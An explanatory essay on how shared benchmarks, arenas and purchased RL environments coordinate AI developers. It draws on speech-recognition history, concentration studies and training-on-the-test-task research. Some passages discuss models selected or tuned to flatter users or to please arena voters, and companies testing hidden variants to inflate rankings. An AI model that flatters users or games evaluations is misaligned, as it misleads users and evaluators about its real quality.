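# Shared benchmarks and simulators as implicit coordination among AI developers

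## How can a shared test coordinate developers who never talk to each other?

AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are public, and competing companies and laboratories that never discuss their designs with each other often run the same ones. They also use the same simulators, which are programs that imitate a setting, such as a road or a game, for a system to act in. This common testing may lead separately built systems to behave in ways that fit together, much as drivers who passed the same licence test do. It may also leave those systems with the same faults, if every team's tests overlook the same things.

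### The parts of a test

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation environment | Everything a developer tests a system in: the tasks, any simulated world, the software that runs the test, and the scoring rule | A practical driving test as a whole, with its route, traffic, examiner and fault sheet |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems | A written exam with the same questions and answer key for every candidate |
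| Evaluation suite | A collection of tests that developers run and report together | A school-leaving certificate listing marks in eight subjects |
| Simulator | Software that imitates a world and responds to what the system does in it | The mock cockpit in which airline pilots practise engine failures |
| Harness | The software that feeds a test to a system, carries out its actions and records the score | The audio player and answer-sheet scanner in a foreign-language listening exam |

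*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks a typical benchmark into a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, the metric is the share of images a model gets right, and current methods reach about 99.87%. Under the definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only once a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods. Benchmarks are therefore partly a subject for the theory of coordination, since nobody can make one alone.

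### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. A focal point is a choice that stands out enough for people to converge on it without communicating. Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Grand Central works as long as each person expects the other to think of it, even if it is no better a meeting place than any other.

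*Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's simple mathematical model of such situations. Two players each choose A or B. If their choices match, each receives 1; if not, each receives 0. Two drivers deciding which side of the road to use are playing this game, since either side works as long as both pick the same one. If they choose at random, they match half the time, and with ten equally good options they would match one time in ten. A focal point lets them match more often than that without communicating.

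A developer choosing a test is in a similar position. A score means little if no rival has reported one on the same test, so each team has a reason to use the test it expects others to use. The analogy is loose, though. Developers can read what others have already published, which makes their problem much easier than that of Schelling's strangers. Their interests also coincide only in part, since each team would prefer a common test on which its own system wins.

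*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes the earliest case on record. Around 1960, two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits by hand, which gave them 1,800 characters on punch cards. Several laboratories were then working on machine reading, each testing its own method on its own samples, and some of them asked for a copy of the cards. Highleyman offered to mail the set to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping, and observed that it might serve as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". He thought a proper standard should be better designed, but the laboratories used this one because it was available and other laboratories had it.

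Datasets still become benchmarks in much this way. In Orr and Kang's account, a team picks a dataset out of convenience or habit, and its model does well and attracts citations. Later teams that want to claim an improvement then have to report results on the same data, and after a few rounds using it no longer seems optional.

A shared test coordinates developers implicitly, by giving them a common reference point that lines up their separate choices without agreement or communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces the idea of such coordination to David Hume, whose example was two men rowing a boat. The boat moves only if they row in time, and they manage this without exchanging promises because each sees that he benefits from keeping stroke if the other does.

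Explicit coordination relies on a written agreement or rule. Two carmakers may sign a contract to buy the same sensor, a committee of engineers from several firms may publish a technical standard for a charging plug, or a legislature may set a speed limit that police enforce with fines. Usually somebody has standing to complain about a breach. By contrast, a developer that drops a popular benchmark breaks no promise and pays no fine, but nobody can tell any longer how its system compares with others.

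Explicit and implicit coordination mix in practice. Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues' *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation* (1994), which describes a new format for a government test of speech recognition, lists its writers as members of a coordinating committee. They came from IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments, Dragon Systems and several universities and institutes, so direct competitors were explicitly coordinating on how their systems would be graded. A laboratory that later adopted the test without having sat on the committee coordinated with its members only implicitly. When a shared test seems to have aligned a group of developers, some of them may have written it together.

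### The Common Task Framework

The arrangement that made such sharing routine arose in American speech research, out of a crisis of trust. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the engineer, gives the main account. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation research. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a published letter. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment," because researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from them.

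Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 to work on speech recognition. His group answered the charge by comparing rival algorithms on stable training and test sets, with a fixed metric that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, adopted the method and extended it to comparing organisations. Every site in the programme received the same training and test material and was graded by the same automatic metric. A government standards institute, now called NIST, acted as referee and prepared the test data. Liberman calls this the "common task method", though "Common Task Framework" is now the usual name.

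Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) describes how speech recognisers were graded on two sets of recordings, one of people reading queries and commands aloud and the other of people speaking spontaneously to an air-travel information system. DARPA funded ten groups, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Texas Instruments and Dragon. It could require these contractors to take the test, but AT&T took part voluntarily and without funding, so the test had become a reference point for outsiders too.

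Researchers complained at first that the frequent grading had sent them back to kindergarten. But the method made it easier for newcomers to enter the field by giving them a well-defined task and the means to attempt it, and it gave funders proof of gradual progress. Raji and colleagues note that teams that used to update their results about twice a year could now check an experiment every hour. According to Liberman, small gains over decades made speech recognition and machine translation usable, without any single breakthrough. In a later talk, *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), Liberman credited the common tasks with building research communities across organisational and national borders.

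The public ranking reached its familiar form with the Netflix Prize, which the film-rental company launched in 2006. Netflix released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 customers and offered $1 million for a recommendation algorithm 10% more accurate than its own. Orr and Kang count over 50,000 participants from 186 countries. A leaderboard showed everyone's progress, and Netflix kept a second test set private so that teams could not tailor their models to it. Strangers on different continents were thus pursuing one number, and each could see how far the others had got. (Netflix never put the winning entry to use. It chained together 104 algorithms, and the company judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering.)

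DARPA and Netflix distributed training data along with the test, which complicates any conclusions drawn from this history. If two systems built in these programmes behaved alike, either the shared test or the shared data could have been the reason.

### Similar, compatible, or wrong together

Discussions of shared tests tend to run together three outcomes that need separate evidence. Driving keeps them apart.

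Suppose two companies that have never spoken each build a self-driving car, and both cars keep to the right. Their similar behavior is compatible because it lets them share a road safely. But if the cars arrive together at a junction and each is programmed to wait until the other has gone, their behavior is still similar and neither ever moves. To be compatible there, one car must go while the other yields. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* lists several customs that achieve this: the driver who will arrive first keeps going, or the one on the more important road does, or the one coming from the right. Each has been the convention at some time and place. A car that follows the first custom and a car that follows the third may each drive safely where its own custom is the norm, but still collide when they meet.

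Finally, suppose both cars fail to see the same obstacle, such as a dark mattress in the lane at night. They share an error, even if they differ in every other respect, including how they brake or choose a route.

A single coincidence of this kind proves little, since any two imperfect systems will sometimes fail on the same case by chance. Errors are correlated when both systems fail on the same case more often than they would if they failed independently, or P(both fail) > P(first fails) × P(second fails). Suppose each car misses 10 obstacles in every 100. If the failures are independent, both cars will miss the same obstacle about once in 100, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If both miss the same obstacle five times in 100, their errors are correlated. If they miss exactly the same obstacles, this happens ten times in 100.

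An ordinary benchmark score averages results over all the items, so both cars score 90% whether their failures overlap completely or not at all. But one system can catch the other's failures only where it doesn't fail too. Homogenized failure occurs when many separately built systems share the same fault, so that none catches what another misses.

A shared test affects each of these outcomes differently. If the scoring rule deducts points for driving on the left, both teams will fix that, and their cars will converge on the right. If every scenario contains only one self-driving car, the test will not reveal that two of them can wait for each other forever. If none of the scenarios includes a mattress, neither team will learn from the test that its car cannot detect one. So a focal point only leads developers to choose the same test. What their systems then have in common depends on what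 the test measures and how hard the developers work to raise their scores.

### Order or a common blind spot

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe benchmarks as a means of "coordinating research programs around shared problems", and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2024), in *The emerging science of benchmarks*, calls them the keystone that holds the machine learning community together. Orr and Kang, who are mostly critical of benchmarks, compare a standard dataset to a regulation basketball court, which makes a win in Toronto comparable to a win in New Orleans. Highleyman's punch cards show how hard it was to compare results without a standard dataset. One method for reading hand-printed characters had a reported accuracy of 78.4%, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced it on their own data, its accuracy was 19.6%.

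There is good evidence that a benchmark's ranking of models holds on other datasets, at least for image recognition. Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that models which rank high on ImageNet, the dominant image benchmark of the 2010s, also rank high on many other datasets, though the accuracy figures do not carry over. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs finished in the same order. Hardt is less confident about language models, because outsiders do not know what text a model has trained on, and because adding a few weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can change the order of the top models.

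Critics of shared tests worry that if every developer relies on the same few, none of them will examine what those tests omit. Raji and colleagues compare broad benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* story that claims to display everything in the whole wide world. They argue that a good score cannot establish general ability, because any dataset is finite and often built from whatever data is at hand. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, accept that evaluation has helped the field but worry about "mindless metrics" and a literature that is turning into one giant leaderboard. Hardt accepts the further criticisms that benchmarks narrow research and that researchers end up building models that exploit accidental patterns in the test data.

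Neither side's best evidence quite establishes the claim about behavior. A stable ranking shows that systems' scores are comparable, not that the systems are compatible. The speech recognisers in Wayne's programme had comparable scores but never had to interact. On the other side, a gap in a test allows a fault to survive but does not determine which fault. Two cars that nobody has tested at night may both miss the mattress, or one may miss the mattress and the other a cyclist, in which case each could still warn the other. The blind spots will coincide only if something pushes the systems toward the same mistake. That could be the test itself, if developers tune to the same quirks in it, but it could equally be shared training data or methods.

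## How much do AI developers really share their tests?

Shared tests can explain much about how AI systems behave only if developers run the same ones. Two recent studies of language models reached different findings about this, which can both be true because the studies examined different things. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, looked at who writes the tests that attract attention and found that a few institutions hold most of the influence over benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, looked at who reports scores and found that nearly two thirds of the benchmarks in companies' announcements were each reported by only one company.

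### Who writes the benchmarks that get noticed

Cebrian and colleagues started from a public registry of 248 language model benchmarks, as it stood in June 2025. They gave each benchmark an authority score, based on its citations in research papers and its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and bookmark other people's:

authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

They then split each benchmark's score equally among the institutions whose researchers wrote it, and added up each institution's shares. A benchmark with 1,000 citations and 1,000 stars scores about 8.6, so four institutions that wrote it would get about 2.2 each. Ten times as many citations would raise the score only to about 10.9. An institution therefore gains far more by writing a second benchmark than by making its first one more famous.

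By this measure, the leading institution held 31% of all authority and the next two held 9.4% and 8.3%, so three of the 424 institutions held about 49%. Model development appeared less concentrated, since the most prolific developer had released 17% of the 418 models in a Stanford catalogue.

These figures conflict with others in the same paper. Cebrian and colleagues also report a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 when one institution holds everything and close to 0 when many institutions hold a little each. A share of 31% contributes 0.31² = 0.096 on its own, yet the reported index is 0.042, which would limit the largest share to about 20%. A table of robustness checks starts from an index of 0.020, which would lower that limit to about 14%. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all equal) to nearly 1 (one holder has everything), is also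 inconsistent. It is 0.89 in the discussion of institutions but 0.675 in the robustness table. A chart of benchmarks by country gives 0.889, so the higher number may have been taken from there by mistake.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that a small group of institutions writes a disproportionate share of the benchmarks people notice. Even a Gini coefficient of 0.675 is very unequal, and the ten leading institutions stay the same whether or not the formula counts GitHub stars. The claim that model-making is more dispersed is harder to defend, because eight developers released about half of the models. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks, but on the paper's own figures they also released close to 90% of the models whose home country is known.

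Authority also measures attention, and researchers cite many tests they never run, sometimes to criticize them. Cebrian and colleagues compared their twenty leading benchmarks with the core tests in HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, and found only three in common. These were MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

### A simulation of how a few tests take over

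To explore what might cause concentration, Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation with 10,000 steps. At each step one evaluator arrives and needs a test. With a small probability, the entry rate, the evaluator publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise the evaluator picks an existing benchmark *i* with probability

P(i) = Aᵢ^α · e^(−βOᵢ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ^α · e^(−βOⱼ)

Aᵢ is the benchmark's popularity so far, which rises by one each time someone picks it. The exponent α is 1.5, so a benchmark twice as popular as another is about 2.8 times as likely to be picked (2^1.5). Network researchers call this preferential attachment, and it resembles the way developers settle on a test because others already use it. Oᵢ is a debt for overuse, which rises with every use and fades while evaluators use other tests. The larger the penalty β, the more evaluators avoid a test that others have overused.

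When almost no new benchmarks entered, one test came to dominate no matter how large the penalty for overuse was. Once the entry rate passed about 0.0001, the Herfindahl index of concentration fell below 0.2 and stayed low almost regardless of the penalty. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that the entry of new tests reduces concentration more than penalties for overuse do.

At an entry rate of 0.0001 per step, a run of 10,000 steps would gain about one new benchmark on average, and more than a third of runs would gain none. The index can fall below 0.2 only if there are at least six benchmarks, since five with equal shares give exactly 0.2. Several must therefore have been there from the start, but Cebrian and colleagues do not give the starting number.

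If the simulation included several benchmarks, the penalty should have had a larger effect than the paper reports. Consider a benchmark with 200 uses and another with one, under the largest penalty, 0.05. Popularity multiplies the more-used benchmark's relative odds of being chosen by about 2,800, but the penalty divides them by about 22,000, so evaluators would be roughly eight times as likely to pick the less-used one. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that new tests break up concentration, though they may well do so in practice.

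### What companies report

Real benchmarks come out much faster than one per run. Baack and colleagues went through the announcements for 139 models from 11 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned. Of the benchmarks companies reported in 2025, 71.9% had come out within the previous three years. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

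| Developers reporting the benchmark | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 146 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 17 |

63.2% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and 89 were used for only one model. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the release announcements. (That percentage fits a total of 94 announcements better than 139, probably because Baack and colleagues counted different sizes of one model as a single release.) The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

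Each benchmark's score is the number of developers multiplied by the number of releases, with the square root taken of the result. A test in ten releases from one company scores 3.2, while a test in ten releases from ten companies scores 10, so a company with many releases cannot push its favourite to the top. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems. Rankings varied by region, even for the leading tests. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones, and MMMU, which tests models on images and text together, ranked second in the West and thirtieth in China.

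Known errors don't seem to deter developers from using a popular test. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report. The exam was new that year, so its use would probably have grown anyway, but developers may also have kept using it because they needed comparable scores.

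Announcements are a poor record of the tests companies run internally. They are partly advertisements, and a company can use a test every day without mentioning it. For instance, none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias, because companies usually keep those results for model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. A well-known benchmark may also not be in use inside a company. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, point out that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from its internal testing because the grading was unreliable. It was one of the most widely reported coding benchmarks at the time.

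### A common core and a long tail

More overlap appears when researchers look beyond announcements. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, drew partly on model cards and found 166 benchmarks that at least two of five laboratories had reported for their flagship models. Baack's count has only 85 benchmarks with two or more developers, even though it covers 11 of them. The periods and counting rules differ, so the two totals are not strictly comparable, but the announcements probably understate how much developers share. (Barres works at Mercor, a company that sells training data and environments to AI laboratories, and so has some interest in showing that existing tests leave gaps.)

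The percentage of benchmarks that only one developer uses also understates how much developers share. Suppose ten developers each report the same ten tests plus five of their own. Of the 60 benchmarks reported, 50 (83%) belong to a single developer, but two thirds of the tests each developer reports are common to all ten. Baack's data roughly resemble this example, with a small common core and many tests that only one or two companies use, though companies share the core much less uniformly. Cebrian's finding that benchmark authorship is concentrated is compatible with this, since a few institutions can write many of the famous tests while companies add dozens of obscure ones.

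Tests with different names can still leave out the same things. Of the fifteen most popular benchmarks in Baack's ranking, ten involve mathematics. Barres and colleagues used a language model to check the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of work in organisations, such as needing somebody's approval or relying on information that other people hold. Only 118 of the benchmarks were described as including any of the six, and only four as relying on information that other people hold. A developer that avoided its rivals' tests could easily have ended up with the same gaps.

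Two companies that list the same benchmark may also have run different tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), frontier developers have no common set of benchmarks, and they sometimes run benchmarks of the same name in different harnesses. Successive versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line, are not directly comparable. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety benchmarks, where metrics with the same name often have incompatible definitions.

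### Arenas and harnesses

Lists of headline benchmarks also miss tests that outsiders run. In a public rating arena such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes, so the same crowd grades rival developers' models whether or not the developers mention it. Baack and colleagues chose their 11 developers partly by rank in Chatbot Arena, so the companies in their fragmented sample were already competing on a common test. Two outside organisations, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, also track models on public benchmarks. Barres and colleagues counted 106 benchmarks across the two in October 2026.

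Developers who choose different tasks may still run them through the same software. In *Scaling Agentic RL*, Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open tools for training AI, describes putting 23 collections of tasks behind one interface. Together they contain more than 365,000 environments, covering programming, command-line work and web research. Each collection previously had its own harness, grading scripts and ways of failing.

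Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* sets out another common interface, with standard commands for starting a task, taking a step and checking the state of the simulated world. According to Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, developers can use the same packaged environment with several training libraries, including one from Meta. Such standards make sharing easier, but they could also spread a grading quirk to many developers at once. It is less clear how many developers have adopted them.

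### Environments for sale

The newest kind of sharing involves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An environment gives the model a task and the means to act. For example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of a holiday-rental website. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that laboratories use the same environments for training and benchmarking. An employee of one company that sells environments estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking.

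Several rival laboratories now buy from the same firms. Jerry Wu, chief executive of Halluminate, a nine-person company that simulates financial work, told Shao (2026) in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that four of the top five closed-source American laboratories are paying customers. The company tests models on financial tasks, then sells laboratories training environments built around the tasks the models fail. In August 2026 it tested seven leading models on 88 tasks based on company acquisitions, and the best average score was 51%.

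Plato, another start-up, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in software, and laboratories use the results to train and test agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Investment also links the firms to the laboratories. Wu says that individual researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in Halluminate. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported that insiders from the same three companies had backed Bespoke Labs, which also makes environments.

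There is also good evidence against widespread sharing. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 sellers of RL environments in January 2026 and found that most worked under exclusive contracts, with one to three customers each. Laboratories also keep their purchases secret, because these can reveal a company's plans. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, a large data supplier, several of Meta's rivals largely stopped using it so that Meta could not see which data they wanted most. Barber and Denain heard that laboratories were building more environments in-house, partly for the same reason.

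Prices give a rough idea of how much sharing sellers expect. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs about four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If the premium mainly makes up for lost sales, sellers expect to lose three or four other buyers by granting exclusivity. The premium also gives a laboratory that needs many environments a strong reason to accept non-exclusive ones. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

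Laboratories that share a supplier may still use different environments. Halluminate, for example, could be selling a different product to each of the four laboratories that Wu describes as its customers. Even then, the same small staff would be designing the tasks and scoring rules, so their habits and oversights could affect all four. American and Chinese laboratories may also share a supplier. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest contractors, sells to both, including Moonshot and Z.ai in China, though they present this as their own judgement and not as something either side has confirmed.

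Open hubs offer environments to anyone. Prime Intellect says in *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) that it gathered more than 400 environments and evaluations from outside contributors in two months, and it now advertises over 2,500 in *Own Your Intelligence*. The company launched its hub as an alternative to the private environments that large laboratories pay for, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, so smaller developers probably depend on it more than the leading laboratories do. The number of environments is also weak evidence of how many developers train on the same ones.

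Laboratories can have overlapping environments without buying or borrowing any. Kourabi and Patel describe a method for turning public code on GitHub into training tasks. A program looks for past repairs that came with a test, restores the broken version, and checks that the test fails before the repair and passes after it. One such project started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336 tasks. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Any other laboratory can search the same public code, so two that have never shared a supplier may still train their models on the same bugs.

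## How does a shared test change what developers build?

Test scores usually influence development in four ways. They give researchers a target, help companies choose which version of a model to release, guide the choice of training data and rewards, and affect which methods conferences accept and sponsors fund. When rival developers use the same test, each of these influences can lead them to change their systems in similar ways.

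### What researchers aim at

Drawing on interviews, archives and publication records, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarks made AI research productive by narrowing its goals. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about what they were trying to build and had no agreed way to tell whose approach worked better. DARPA's speech competitions gave them a single measure, the share of words a program transcribed correctly. In the first competition, in 1987, a program that guessed words from statistical patterns narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's system of hand-written rules. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively.

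Everyone knew the measure was crude, since it did not account for meaning or idiom and weighted trivial words the same as important ones. A system also earned no credit for being easy to explain or for needing little data. Researchers who cared about those qualities could still pursue them, but they would not win the competition.

The choice of tasks in a benchmark also affects which designs developers copy. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, re-ranked about 55 language model designs by their scores on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the designs were variations on one architecture, so small differences in score could easily reorder them. Even so, a design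 may look superior because it suits the tasks that the field happened to adopt. Laboratories that each picked their own four tasks would end up copying different winners, but a shared suite leads them all to copy the same one, even though an equally reasonable suite might have favored another design.

Regulation may strengthen the influence of benchmarks on what developers build. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the European Commission reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, points out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A developer might ignore a popular leaderboard, but would find that harder to do with a test that helps determine its legal duties.

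### Picking the best of many candidates

A company usually ends a project with several candidate models, trained on slightly different data or with different settings, and has to choose one to release. Suppose that 10% of candidates have a flaw that happens to raise the test score, such as a habit of flattering the user. A developer who tests ten candidates and releases the best one avoids the flaw only if all ten lack it, so the chance of releasing a flawed model is

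1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Two developers who do this separately will both release a model with the flaw 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), even though neither wants the flaw or copies it from the other. If each released a candidate at random, both models would have the flaw 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

The calculation assumes that any candidate with the flaw outscores every candidate without it, and that candidates are independent, within each company and between the two. Real projects will break these assumptions, sometimes badly.

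| Situation | One developer has the flaw | Both have it |
|---|---|---|
| Each releases a random candidate | 10% | 1% |
| Best of ten, and a flawed candidate always wins | 65% | 42% |
| Best of ten, and a flawed candidate wins half the time when there is one | 33% | 11% |
| Best of ten, but a developer's candidates all have the flaw or all lack it | 10% | 1% |
| The same, and both developers start from one base model that passes on the flaw | 10% | 10% |
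| Best of ten, and a flawed candidate always loses | almost never | almost never |

Candidates from one company often descend from the same base model. If all of them inherit the flaw or none do, the test can't select for or against it. If two companies also start from the same base model, they share the flaw ten times as often as chance would predict, even if the test has no effect. The last row shows the benign case, in which the test penalizes the flaw. A developer then releases it only if all ten candidates have it, which happens once in ten billion tries. Whether selection spreads or removes a flaw depends on how the test scores it.

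The 42% equals the product of the two developers' separate rates, so strictly speaking it is not a correlation. The correlation appears when there are many possible flaws and the test rewards only some of them. Suppose there are ten, each present in 10% of candidates, and the test rewards one. Averaged over all ten, a developer has a given flaw 15.5% of the time, so two independent developers should share it 2.4% of the time. The two developers here share it 5.1% of the time, because the test has pushed both toward the same flaw.

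Companies do select in this way. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected data from the voting site Chatbot Arena and found that some companies had been testing many unreleased versions there. They traced 27 private variants to Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. The companies did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped. With 27 independent candidates, the 65% in the example would rise to 94%. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and began the study after concluding that the site was showing its own model to visitors too rarely.)

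How much a company gains by this is in dispute. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing twenty. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, because the expected best score can only rise with more variants. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the scores. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this fades as new votes come in.

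Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site, entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be luck, as Arena said. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and their margins barely overlapped.

Arena's argument about fading applies when a company picks a version that happened to draw generous voters, because later voters will correct the score. The advantage will last if voters really do prefer that version, and Arena says a good benchmark should help companies find such models. But selecting for a lasting preference could also give rival models the same flaw, because voters who like flattery will go on liking it whichever company's model they are judging.

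The Llama 4 release shows that a company may customize a model to please those voters. The arena's operators said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version to the site separately.

### Training for the kind of question

A developer can also prepare a model for a test before there are any candidates to choose from. Copying the test's questions into the training data is cheating, but many other methods are legitimate. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls these "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of what a benchmark asks for when training a model, without necessarily using its questions. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training text to look more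 like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the mixture of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores that different mixtures produced.

To estimate how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. They compared models from before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such preparation, using the equation

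A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to train it, and c is the point where performance begins to rise above r, the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

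The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. After this training, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Models trained with more computation still scored higher after the extra training, so it had not erased every difference between models. In a further experiment that reversed the process, the researchers gave the extra training only to copies of the older models. These copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had. Giving both groups the extra training closed the gap again.

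The most telling result is that newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions, with no sign that they knew more. ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally scored by checking which of several answers a model finds most probable, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no advantage under this scoring. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers scored MMLU without showing the options, that lead disappeared.

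So models from separate companies acquired the same skill over the same period, and a popular test rewarded that skill. This is good evidence that shared tests influence behavior, but it doesn't establish that the developers all prepared for the test on purpose. Most keep their training data secret, and some may have picked up exam questions just by collecting more of the web. The study also measured a shared strength, and models that share a strength don't necessarily share mistakes.

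Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparatory training before comparing them. When they did this, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. They compare the approach to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners used to thin air had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. Equal training for models requires enough suitable training material, and it works only on models that outsiders can train.

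Some prompts repeat even in an arena with no fixed questions, which may make it easier to prepare for. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They trained three copies of a model, with arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training data, and compared them with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the arena.

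| Share of arena data in training | Wins against the Llama model on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a lot on arena-style prompts but not on MMLU. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed list of prompts with answers judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show for certain how human voters would judge the model. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as the arena does, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that figure is for models in general and may not hold for one trained specifically on arena prompts.

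The arena can also supply rivals with the same data. It may send a visitor's question to two companies at once, and a company that runs its own model can keep every question it receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all arena data. They think companies probably use this data, though they have no direct evidence of it.

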